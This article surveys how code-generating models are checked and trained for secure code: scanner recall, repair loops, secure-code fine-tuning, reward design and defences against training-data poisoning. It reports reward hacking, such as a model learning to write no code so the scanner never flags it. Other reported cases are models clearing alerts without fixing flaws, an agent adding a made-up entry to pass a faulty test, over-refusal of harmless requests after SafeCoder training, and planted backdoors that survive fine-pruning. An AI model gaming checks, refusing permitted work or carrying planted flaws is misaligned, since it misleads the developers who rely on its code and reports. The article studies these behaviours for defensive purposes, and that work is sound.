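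| Vulnerabilities in the agents' code | Stopped | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 49,500 | 1% |

GitHub's statement is consistent with all three rows. It also omits the number of changes checked, so a reader can't tell whether the tools flagged one change in ten or one in ten thousand. The "potential" problems it reports may include false alarms and flaws that a human reviewer would have caught anyway.

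A larger count next year would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the tools had improved, that agents were writing more code, or that their code had become less secure.

GitHub could measure the miss rate by having experts examine a random sample of the changes that passed. Suppose the tools checked 100,000 changes and correctly stopped 500, and experts then found vulnerabilities in 10 of 1,000 changes that had passed. About 1% of the 99,500 changes that passed, or roughly 995, would be vulnerable, so the tools would have caught about a third of all the vulnerable changes. GitHub could also put known flaws into test projects and count how many the tools report. This takes less expert time, but the result depends on how closely the chosen flaws resemble the ones that agents produce.

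### Speed, false alarms and coverage

Speed matters most when checking a line completed during typing, because a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has moved on. There isn't time to run the code or do most analysis of the whole project. A quick filter can sensibly look for flaws visible in a few lines, such as a password in the code or a database command assembled from user input, but it can't be expected to determine whether a function elsewhere has already checked a file name.

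How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens when the filter flags a suggestion. Suppose a programmer receives 200 suggestions a day, four of them vulnerable, and the filter performs as it did in the first test by Chan and colleagues. It would flag two or three of the vulnerable suggestions and nine or ten of the secure ones. If the model silently replaces flagged suggestions, losing ten secure ones a day does little harm. If the filter shows the programmer a warning for each flag, about four in five warnings are wrong. Chan and colleagues chose their 1% alert rate after feedback from early users, and they warn that false alarms can lead programmers to ignore the tool.

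When an agent writes the change, coverage can come before speed, because few people will mind if a 20-minute task takes 25. The checks can run from quickest to slowest, starting with secrets and dependencies, then a full scan, and then attacks on the code that handles outside input. The scan can flag even unlikely problems if a later check confirms them before a person sees them.

Just adding scanner rules is a poor use of the extra time. Lunghi and colleagues tested scanners on tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the answers. The scanners flagged at least three-quarters of the working programs, and a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than any other. Running attacks, as Pourleyli and colleagues did, adds a different kind of evidence and usually takes only minutes for each suspected flaw.

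GitHub's automatic checks on agents cover only the code an agent writes. When a programmer builds a feature from a hundred accepted completions, each completion gets only the quick filter, and nothing examines the assembled program unless the project has set up its own scan.

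## Blocking, repairing or regenerating flagged code

When a check flags a suggestion, a coding tool can withhold it, show it with a warning, ask the model for a new one, or give the model the alert and ask it to repair the code. The best choice depends mainly on how often the check is wrong and how much work the suggestion contains.

Withholding flagged code is the simplest response, and the programmer loses little when the suggestion is a single line. But withholding discards a lot of good code if the check raises many false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues ran Bandit and Semgrep on 211 working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written for RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the answers. Based on the percentages they report, the scanners flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs and 99 of the 115 secure ones. A tool that withheld every flagged program would have delivered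 only 22 of the 211, six of them insecure.

A warning leaves the decision to the programmer, who may know that a flagged file name always comes from trusted code. It works only if the programmer hasn't learned from false alarms to ignore it. A warning is more useful with a proposed repair. GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) describes CodeQL alerts that come with an explanation and a proposed change. The change can cover several files, and the programmer can accept, edit or dismiss it.

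Regenerating flagged code can work because the model may write secure code on its next attempt. This doesn't require the model to interpret the alert, and a false alarm leads only to another attempt. But code with a flaw that the check can't detect will pass on any attempt.

Repairing flagged code means telling the model what is wrong and keeping the rest of its work. Keeping that work matters most for coding agents, since restarting a 20-minute task over one alert would be wasteful. However, the model may break code that was fine, or remove the alert without fixing the flaw.

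### Repair and regeneration at equal cost

A repair loop calls the model several times, so comparing it with a single attempt is unfair. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, allowed both repair and regeneration four calls per task. For regeneration, the model wrote four programs. The test software discarded those that failed the task's visible examples and kept the one with the fewest and least serious alerts. For repair, the model wrote one program and then received up to three alerts per round, security alerts first. The software kept a revision only if it passed the visible examples and reduced the number of alerts.

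These are the averages for the four models, calculated from the published scores:

| Measure | One attempt | Best of four attempts | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security alert | 45% | 36% | 15% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 37% | 43% | 42% |

On CWEval and BaxBench, which run the code and attack it, the difference between repair and regeneration was within the margin of error for every model. Repair looks far better in the first row, but the alerts in that row come partly from the scanners that guided the repairs.

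Repair also seemed to damage some working code. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, it lowered the share of working answers by 5 to 10 percentage points for three of the four models, even though every revision had to pass the visible tests. Kadam found no loss on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. The models had probably seen HumanEval+ before, so the loss may be limited to that benchmark.

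Regeneration is therefore a reasonable default for short functions. It needs no repair instructions, and the attempts can run in parallel. The experiment is less informative about an agent's changes to a large project, where each new attempt means redoing the whole task.

### Giving the model alerts as it writes

A tool can also return an alert before the model has finished the program. Lunghi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Both run Semgrep each time the model completes a line, if the code so far is valid Python. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software stops the model, deletes the code from the flagged part onwards, adds the alert to the model's input, and lets the model continue.

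The two strategies differ in where they put the alert. *Comment* writes it into the program as a remark that the next lines will avoid the problem. *Steering* adds it to the user's request, along with a recommendation that another model had prepared for the rule that triggered the alert and an instruction to ignore the recommendation if it conflicts with the task. If the same alert returns, the model starts writing the program over, because an early choice, such as which library to import, may be causing the problem.

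The researchers compared these strategies with three existing methods that work on finished programs:

- FDSP gives the model Bandit's report, asks for several possible fixes and repairs the code with each until Bandit raises no alert. The researchers also ran a version with Semgrep.
- PromSec has the model rewrite the program from an altered diagram of its structure, and uses Bandit only to score the results.
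- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without a scanner.

The experiments used DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks, none of which used the guiding scanners to judge security. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests, and the 84 BaxBench tasks involve attacks on a running web application. A language model judged the code for the 73 RiskyPy tasks, and its verdicts matched those of two experts about as well as the experts' verdicts matched each other.

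The table gives the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure. The last column compares how much text the model wrote with how much it wrote without guidance.

| Strategy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy | Tokens on RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.4% | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Comment | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 34.8% | 28.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
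| FDSP with Bandit | 31.2% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 30.2% | 24.6% | 61.6% | 8.5× |
| PromSec | 29.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 24.1× |
| Self-Refine | 31.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

No strategy improved on unguided generation on all three benchmarks. On RiskyPy, Steering came close to the best result with less than a fifth of the tokens. It raised the share of programs judged secure from 54.3% to 77.6% but lowered the share that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner, so much of the gain may come from prompting the model to address security.

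Steering saves tokens but not time, because it runs Semgrep after every line and restarts the model. It took about 19 seconds per program on RiskyPy, 9.6 times as long as unguided generation, which is too slow for completing a line in an editor.

For the two Qwen models, no strategy produced a significant gain on any benchmark, and two strategies, PromSec and FDSP with Bandit, produced significant losses. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss for two other small models. Asked to repair their code whenever Bandit raised an alert, the models produced fewer working programs, with the share falling from 57% to 30% for one and from 72% to 38% for the other.

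### When an alert leads to a good repair

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that returning alerts helps only if the scanner can detect the flaw, the model can repair it, and the alert is compatible with the task.

The scanners seldom detected the flaws on SecEvalPlus. Across three runs, DeepSeek wrote 347 working programs, of which 215 failed a security test. The scanners flagged nine of those 215, or 4.2%, and the highest rate for any model's code was 5.6%. Even a model that repaired every flagged program perfectly would have left more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged.

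Some alerts are harder to fix than others, depending on the rule that raised them. One Semgrep rule flags Python's standard parser for XML, a common data format, because hostile files can exploit it. Developers can fix this by switching to a safer parser with nearly the same commands. Another rule flags `eval`, which runs text as code. A calculator that uses `eval` to evaluate what the user types needs a new way of reading formulas, which is a much larger change.

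With Steering, DeepSeek turned 21 of 33 programs with an `eval` alert into working, secure ones and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B fixed two of 63 and broke 23. The smaller Qwen model fixed none of 19 and broke six. Within the Qwen family, five times as many parameters made little difference. DeepSeek differs from both Qwen models in family and release date as well as size, so the cause of its advantage is unclear. Today's leading models would probably get results closer to DeepSeek's.

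The most surprising failures came from alerts that contradicted the task. BaxBench requires each web application to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect to it. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose a program meant to stay private. The rule raised an alert in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. In 79 of them, the models removed the required setting, although the instructions in Steering put the task first. They typically replaced it with an address that only the same machine can reach.

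When applications stopped working, the code also looked safer, because an attack can't succeed against an application it can't reach. With Steering, attacks succeeded against 22.2% of DeepSeek's applications, down from 32.1%, but the share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

The models did not act on every alert. When a rule flagged requests to user-supplied web addresses, which many RiskyPy tasks require, DeepSeek's code still triggered the alert in 53.4% of cases. But instructing a model to ignore unsuitable alerts is evidently unreliable. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing such alerts before the model sees them. They also suggest requiring the model to either fix the code or justify the flagged behaviour from the task's specification.

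*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a system in which one agent reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding project, then decides whether the alert is real. If it is, a second agent repairs the code. Otherwise, the second agent adds a note that suppresses the alert. The system accepts a change only if the project still builds, the alert is gone, no new alerts have appeared, and the project's tests pass.

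The researchers tested the system on 1,000 alerts from SonarQube, a code quality scanner, in 106 Java projects. It classed 30.4% of the alerts as false. In one such case, SonarQube reported an unused variable, which its documentation advised deleting, but an outside library used the variable to generate code, so deleting it would have broken the program. The researchers checked 291 cases by hand and judged 91.8% of the classifications and 86.3% of the final changes correct. Each alert took about four minutes and cost about three cents. SonarQube reports untidy code as well as vulnerabilities, so the figures may not hold for security alerts alone. Wrongly suppressing a security alert is worse than leaving it open, because nobody is likely to look at a suppressed alert again.

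### Why the guiding scanner should not grade the repair

One way to check whether repairs improve security is to count the programs that still have alerts. Lunghi and colleagues used RiskyPy to compare Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP with unguided code on three models. In all 12 comparisons, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points.

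The independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two of the 12 comparisons, both with DeepSeek. The small number of tasks can't explain the difference, because the share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the 12.

The number of scanner alerts can fall without the code becoming more secure. About half of the flagged working programs were secure to begin with, so clearing their alerts doesn't make them safer. A model can also replace the flagged code with something equally insecure that the scanner has no rule for, or fix the reported flaw and leave another. In 9% to 12% of the cases on RiskyPy where Semgrep had interrupted the model, the final program worked and no longer triggered the alert but was still insecure.

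A clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure, and it is therefore even weaker evidence after a model has changed the code specifically to clear the scanner's alerts. Any remaining flaws may also be harder to find, because the usual tool no longer flags them.

A second scanner is a limited check on repairs guided by the first. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues used Semgrep to check programs repaired with Bandit's guidance. Semgrep passed about a third of the programs before the repairs and about 80% afterward. But Bandit and Semgrep have rules for many of the same patterns, including `eval` and the standard XML parser, so a change that satisfies one will often satisfy the other. Working attacks are a better check because they miss flaws for different reasons than scanners do. For `read_document`, an attack that retrieved the secret planted outside the folder would show that the repair had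 failed, even if the scanner reported no problem.

### GitHub's agentic autofix

In July 2026, GitHub released a preview of a tool that repairs code flagged by CodeQL and other companies' scanners. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), a programmer assigns an alert to Copilot, which explores the project, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL, trying again if the alert remains. Copilot then opens a draft pull request that explains the fix and lists the steps taken to confirm it. Writing a fix usually takes two to four minutes.

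Rerunning the analysis is worthwhile because it catches fixes that still violate the original rule, but it confirms only that the alert has gone. For example, Copilot might repair the first `read_document` with the faulty check from GitHub's documentation, which lets users into a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the permitted folder's name. If CodeQL accepts that check as a sanitizer, the alert will disappear even though the flaw remains. A fix that refused every request would also clear the alert, but it would make the function useless.

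Copilot's coding agent normally also runs the project's own tests, which should catch a function that refuses everything. They would catch access to the neighbouring folder only if someone had written a test for it. The reviewer of the draft should therefore check whether an attacker can still get out of the folder, not just whether the alert has closed.

The confirmation doesn't cover every alert either. GitHub's *Autofix for code scanning* states that Copilot reruns CodeQL with its code-scanning set of rules. Copilot therefore can't confirm a fix for an alert from a project's custom rules or from CodeQL's extended security set. A project with its own rule for missing login checks, for example, would have to rerun that rule itself to check a fix. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools.

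### Repairing against tests fixed in advance

Working tests can guide a repair in place of a scanner. If the model writes them after seeing its own code, however, it may simply test what the code already does. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, avoid this by fixing the tests first. Their system, SecGent, works as follows:

1. It searches MITRE's catalogue for the five weaknesses most relevant to the task.
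2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test, based on the task and those weaknesses. The system then freezes both.
3. A coding agent, which knows the weaknesses but can't see the tests, writes the program.
4. The system runs the tests in a container. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the error messages and can propose up to two repairs.
5. The system keeps a repair only if it improves one test result and worsens neither.

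The last rule can be written with two scores, *f* for the functional test and *s* for the security test, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

```text
keep the repair only if  f_new >= f_old  and  s_new >= s_old
                    and  f_new + s_new > f_old + s_old
```

If a repair secures a program by breaking it, the program's functionality and security scores change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the system rejects the repair. Scanner alerts caused this kind of damage on BaxBench.

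Al Mamun and Uddin tested SecGent on CWEval, whose own tests played no part in the repairs. It had the highest share of working, secure programs for all five models they tried, ahead of four other methods. They published separate results without the repair step for three of the models:

| Model | Plain request | SecGent without repair | SecGent with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.9% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
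| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 54.6% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 89.4% | 92.1% |

Most of the gain came before any repair, when the coding agent learned which weaknesses to avoid. The researchers did not compare repair with generating several programs and keeping one that passed the frozen tests, so regeneration might have worked as well with the same resources.

Across all five models, SecGent accepted repairs to 291 programs. By CWEval's tests, 71 of these programs became both working and secure, and 11 that had been both no longer were. Of the 71, 66 had not worked before the repair. One was meant to redirect users only to `example.com` and its subdomains. It correctly rejected an outside address that contained that name, but it also rejected `music.example.com`. The functional test exposed the mistake, and the security test ensured that the repaired program still rejected the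 outside address. The tests therefore mainly helped to restore features that the models had broken, often through measures meant to make the code secure.

Most of the 11 losses came from faulty tests. One task asked for a list of a folder's contents, and the generated test wrongly required the folder's own name to appear in it. The coding agent added a made-up entry, the test passed, and the system kept a repair that broke a correct program. Some security tests gave credit for unsafe behaviour. A model will follow a wrong test much as it follows a wrong alert, and the rule against lowering a score protects only what the tests measure.

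Al Mamun and Uddin propose checking each security test on a vulnerable program and a corrected one before relying on the test. The two versions of `read_document` make this check possible for path traversal tests.

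## How testing relates to training models for secure code

To deal with poisoned code models, Aghakhani and colleagues proposed testing the suggestions or finding training methods that resist manipulation. Most research on secure-code training instead aims to reduce ordinary mistakes. A model that has learned to check file paths in typical web functions may still have a planted flaw that appears only in one company's code. Keeping poisoned data out of training doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either, because the model can still copy the careless habits of honest programmers.

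### Steering a model with a learned prefix

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, a method that makes a model more likely to write secure code without changing the model's parameters. As a model reads a file, it stores what it has read as long lists of numbers. SVEN puts a short set of extra lists, called a prefix, before these, as if the model had read something before the file began. Training searches for the numbers in the prefix that make secure code most likely. The prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size, so a small amount of data is enough to train it.

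He and Vechev picked about 1,600 programs by hand from security fixes on GitHub. Where a fix changed the code, the training pushed the model towards the new version and away from the old one. Where the code stayed the same, the training penalised any departure from the model's original predictions, to preserve its ability to write working code.

The prefix raised the share of secure programs from CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 59.1% to 92.3%. He and Vechev also trained an opposite prefix to see how far they could degrade the model, and it lowered the share to 36.8%. They reported that coding ability stayed close to the original. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of HumanEval problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

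### Fine-tuning on secure and insecure pairs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its parameters. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presented SafeCoder, which adds security examples to the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each example has a request and two programs that fulfil it, one secure and one not. In one pair, the secure program creates a 2,048-bit encryption key and the insecure program creates a 1,024-bit key, which is too short.

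Only the tokens that differ between the two programs count. Training adjusts the model to make these two quantities small:

```text
secure program:    - sum of log P(token)      over the differing tokens
insecure program:  - sum of log(1 - P(token)) over the differing tokens
```

*P* is the probability the model gives a token at that point in the program. If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.1. When the researchers counted all the tokens, the share of secure code was 11 to 12 percentage points lower.

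Suitable pairs are rare. He and colleagues started with 145 million changes to public GitHub projects and used keywords and size limits to cut them to 150,000. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of the projects, and it confirmed that 1,211 changes had removed a vulnerability. After balancing the types of flaw, the researchers had 465 examples, to which they added the SVEN data.

Six small models trained this way wrote secure code about 90% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% after the same training without the security examples. Their first-attempt scores on HumanEval were 0.9 to 2.7 points lower. But on types of weakness missing from the training data, three of the four models tested hardly improved or got slightly worse. The models seem to have learned particular fixes rather than how to write secure code in general. CodeQL also both selected the training pairs and graded the results.

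*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of real examples by having the model generate its own. Another model writes programming tasks likely to produce a particular weakness, and the model in training attempts them. When a static analyser flags an answer, the model receives the analyser's finding and repairs the code. If the repaired version passes the analyser, the two versions form a pair used to train the model to prefer the repaired one.

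A model trained only on such pairs may add the same safety measures everywhere, even where they break the program. ProSec therefore includes ordinary tasks, where the training favours the ordinary answer over the one with the security fix. Xu and colleagues reported that their models were 25% to 35% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data, with no loss of coding ability. They measured security on CyberSecEval, whose grader is also a static analyser.

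### Rewarding secure code

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can find solutions that weren't in any examples, including ways to score well without doing the task.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to reason about security rules before writing code, and then rewarded it whenever CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, found no serious problem. The model learned to write no code at all, which CodeGuru never flags. The researchers then reserved the full reward of 1 for answers that contained secure code, and gave 0.8 for a refusal, since some of the requests were malicious. Code in the security tasks still didn't have to work to earn the full reward, but the model practised writing working code on other tasks, which had functional tests.

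Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the scanner with a small language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities, because scanners were too slow and often needed code that compiles. Their system, SecCoderX, also compares each answer with the one the model gave before training:

```text
reward = format + security + length + security x length x (1 + similarity)
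```

*Security* is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. *Length* is 1 if the answer is about as long as the old one and falls to −2 if its length is very different. *Similarity* measures how closely the syntax trees of the two answers match, from 0 to 1. *Format* is 1 if the answer is properly presented.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Insecure, same length as before | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
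| Secure, same length, 90% similar | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.8 = 7.8 |
| Secure because it is almost empty | 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3 |

An almost empty answer therefore scores worse than an insecure one. But the formula doesn't measure whether the code works. It uses similarity to the old answer as a proxy, which doesn't help if the old answer was broken.

The judge is also unreliable. On four labelled code datasets, it had an average recall of 81% and a precision of 59%, so about four in ten of its alarms were false.

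A model can't learn from a reward that gives every answer the same score. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined a reward for working code with one for security, but Bandit found no problems in the paper's small evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't show any gain in security.

### Results from other teams

SafeCoder and ProSec did well in their developers' own tests. Two other teams later ran them on CWEval. The table shows the share of code that both worked and was secure. The middle column gives partial credit for code that passed only some of the functional tests.

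| Security training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, tested by Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, tested by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 48% |
| SafeCoder | 16.0% | 20% |
| ProSec | 25.0% | 56% |
| The testers' own method | 34.3% | 52% |

SafeCoder more than halved the share in both tests. But with SafeCoder, the larger model solved only 48.8% of HumanEval+ problems, down from 79.9%, and answered only 26.3% of a set of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, down from 90.1%. Much of SafeCoder's apparent security came from the model refusing to help. ProSec did better than no training in one test and worse in the other.

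Both teams had rival methods to promote and may not have got the best results from the older ones. They also used models already trained to follow instructions, which He and colleagues had said SafeCoder did not yet handle. Still, the two teams agree closely about SafeCoder.

The newer methods avoided this damage but achieved little on the same benchmark. SecCoderX gained 1.4 points on the model in the table and 3.9 on a smaller one, but lost 0.9 on a third. Its headline improvement of about 10% is relative, and equals 2 to 3.5 points on the average of two benchmarks. PurpCode's four-point gain is probably a single task, because every score in that column is a multiple of four, which suggests that the test has 25 tasks. These gains also come from the developers' own tests.

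Tessa and colleagues, who were not promoting a rival, tested SVEN and SafeCoder on 67 Python tasks, with ten attempts at each. CodeQL found no flaw in about 65% of the attempts for either method. Only 5.8% of SVEN's attempts and 3.0% of SafeCoder's passed tests of both function and security. The researchers didn't report the same test for untrained models, so the low figures may partly reflect old, weak models and hard tasks. (The paper also gives combined rates of 7.0% and 10.2% under a rule that adds further checks. Extra checks can't raise the number of programs that pass, so the lower figures are safer to use.)

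### Training that resists poisoning

None of these methods was tested for resistance to poisoning. Security training might happen to correct a planted flaw if it covers the same weakness in similar code. It could also introduce new flaws, because methods like SafeCoder collect their examples from public projects, where an attacker can publish insecure code labeled as a fix.

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned files before training. Aghakhani and colleagues discuss several ways to do this besides scanning for insecure code. If defenders know the trigger or the code the attacker wants the model to suggest, they can find most poisoned files with a simple search, but they rarely know either. Looking for groups of nearly identical files works only until the attacker varies them. A third approach is to look for training files that produce unusual activity inside the model. Schuster and colleagues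 had tried two such methods, and both discarded too many unpoisoned files.

Fine-pruning tries to repair a model after it has been poisoned. It is based on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons (the network's small computing units) that are mostly inactive during ordinary work. The defender runs the model on clean code, removes the least active neurons, and then retrains the model on clean code to restore its abilities.

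Aghakhani and colleagues tried this on a model with 350 million parameters that they had poisoned in three ways to suggest code with a path traversal flaw. They removed 4% of the neurons in certain layers and retrained the model ten times over on 10,000 clean files. They repeated the experiment with ten poisoned files among the 10,000. The table shows how often at least one of ten suggestions contained the planted flaw.

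| Poisoning method | Before the defence | After, with clean files | After, with ten poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| B | 77.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| C | 55% | 25% | 25% |

With clean files, the defence cut the attacks' success rates by 25 to 30 percentage points, but the two strongest attacks still worked more than half the time. The share of HumanEval problems the models solved within 50 attempts fell by an average of 1.25 points, to 13.2%. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results. Some of the benefit may have come from the retraining alone, since the attacks also tended to weaken when the researchers simply trained the models for longer.

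The ten poisoned files made up only 0.1% of the data, but they completely cancelled the defence's effect after three rounds of retraining and still weakened it against two of the three attacks after ten rounds. A defender therefore needs a collection small enough to check thoroughly but varied enough to represent everything the model does. Reliably certifying such a collection would require solving much of the original problem.

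This was one experiment on one type of flaw in a very small model. Aghakhani and colleagues considered fine-pruning promising enough to develop further, but their results don't support relying on it.

### Tests as filter, reward and exam

Every method described here for reducing ordinary mistakes relies on tests at some point, and a test can do three different jobs.

Testing can filter the examples a model learns from. Liu and colleagues collected almost 92,000 pieces of supposedly vulnerable Python for PurpCode, but CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in only 7.9% of them. Strict filtering keeps out mislabelled examples, but it also removes examples of vulnerabilities that the scanner misses, so the model doesn't learn from them. The editor filter that Chan and colleagues trained on CodeQL's results has the same limitation.

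A test used as a training reward has to grade huge numbers of answers quickly. Liu and colleagues got CodeGuru to check thousands of snippets in under a minute by grouping them. Unlike a filter, a reward test also has to hold up under training, which strengthens any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the test.

As a final exam, a test measures whether the training worked, and for this it has to differ from the tests used in training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 400 of them insecure, and the scanner used in training recognises 240 of those. Suppose also that training eliminates every flaw the scanner recognises and no others. Leaving false alarms aside, the counts would be:

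| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 400 | 160 |
| Insecure programs that the scanner flags | 240 | 0 |
| Insecure programs caught by an unrelated test that finds half of all flaws | 200 | 80 |

Training has made the model much safer, but an exam that used the same scanner couldn't confirm this. The model would get a perfect score, but so would one that had only learned to write flaws the scanner misses, just as a repair can clear an alert without fixing the flaw. The scanner would also be useless for checking the new model's code before delivery, because it would catch none of the remaining flaws (its recall would be zero). Training a model on a test therefore makes that test less useful for other purposes.

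Switching to another scanner may not be enough to reveal the damage from training. SafeCoder raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure code from 39.6% to 97.9% on CodeLMSec, a benchmark graded by CodeQL. But the same model's share of working, secure code fell from 48% to 20% on CWEval, which runs the code rather than only scanning it.

The test tasks also have to be new to the model. Liu and colleagues kept code from the benchmarks they planned to use out of their training data and searched their prompts for close copies. The test should include weaknesses that the training didn't cover, since that is how He and colleagues discovered that SafeCoder's training didn't carry over to other weaknesses. A developer who runs the same test on many versions of a model and always keeps the best one gradually makes the test part of the training.

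### The AAAI symposium paper

In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's exams are too easy. They presented the paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It reviews SVEN, SafeCoder and three other methods and identifies five problems:

- Researchers test mostly with clear, cooperative prompts.
- They measure security and functionality on separate tasks.
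- They rely on static analysis to decide what is secure.
- Each team uses different tasks and tools, so 80% secure in one paper can't be compared with 80% in another.
- The research inherits wider problems of AI testing, such as leaked test data and results from small models that may not apply to large ones.

They illustrate the third problem with a function that a SVEN-steered model wrote. The function loads data from a web request in a way that can let an attacker run code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it, but CodeQL reported nothing because it stopped tracking the tainted data at a block of error-handling code. For the second problem, they cite a 2024 test by Fu and colleagues in which 71.91% of SVEN's code was secure but only 29.14% was both secure and correct.

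Their main proposals are joint tests of security and functionality, and adversarial stress tests, which change the wording of a prompt or the code around it to see whether the model still writes secure code. They reason that security depends on the worst case, so a good average score on ordinary requests proves little. They also want researchers to specify the attacker they assume, report results by type of weakness, and combine scanners, AI judges and tests that run the code. Their most ambitious idea is to analyze the program's meaning during generation, so that the model chooses each token partly based on where untrusted data can go.

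Much of the paper consists of hypotheses, but the group's audit supports the call for stress tests. When the researchers reversed the security advice in a prompt's comments, the share of SVEN's code that CodeQL classified as secure fell by 13 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. Those drops are partly the result of the models following the comments. Rewriting the comments as a student's informal questions is a harmless change, so the 9-point drop it caused in SVEN's rate is more worrying, though SafeCoder's rate fell by less than 3 points.

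For high-stakes uses, Tessa and colleagues suggest combining tools and counting code as secure only if it passes every check. If the scanners raise as many false alarms as CodeQL and Semgrep did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, this rule will make models look worse than they are. It could also penalise a training method for producing good code in an unfamiliar style.

### Which should come first

The best argument for putting training first is that it improves every suggestion, while a test can only reject code. This includes lines completed in an editor, where there is no time to test the code by attacking it. Training also reduces the number of insecure programs that a later check misses. If 400 programs in 1,000 are insecure, a check with 80% recall misses 80 of them, but if training has reduced the 400 to 50, it misses only 10. However, a check's precision falls as insecure code becomes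 rarer, so a better model needs a check with a lower false-positive rate.

The published evidence for training is much weaker than the argument for it. The methods have been tried only on models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, most of them far smaller, and the most reliable gains in working, secure code are a few points. Each new model also needs its own training.

It may be possible to prevent ordinary mistakes without training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, BRACE, in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. One language model reads the task and lists the weaknesses most likely to arise. BRACE looks these up in a local copy of MITRE's catalogue and adds their descriptions and remedies to the prompt. Across 12 models, including six leading commercial ones, the average share of CWEval code that both worked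 and was secure rose from 49.7% to 69.6%.

On another benchmark, which measures only security, 33.9% of answers were secure with a general request for secure code, 44.2% with BRACE's prompt when the weaknesses were chosen at random, and 91.2% with BRACE itself. The models could evidently avoid many of these flaws when the prompt named the right one. Most of the success of Al Mamun and Uddin's SecGent came the same way. For a capable model, a good prompt may achieve much of what security training is meant to do, though it requires an extra call to a model and depends on naming the right risk.

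The case for testing first is stronger for poisoning. Nobody can vet all the public code that a large model learns from, and fine-pruning left the planted flaws in place much of the time. Testing each suggestion doesn't require clean data or knowledge of the trigger, although it helps only when the planted code is insecure.

Even a developer who puts training first has to build the final evaluation before starting, because without a joint test SafeCoder's losses would have looked like success. Scanners are fast enough to filter examples and reward answers during training. Working attacks are slower and fail for different reasons than scanners do, so they are worth reserving for the final evaluation and the check before delivery.
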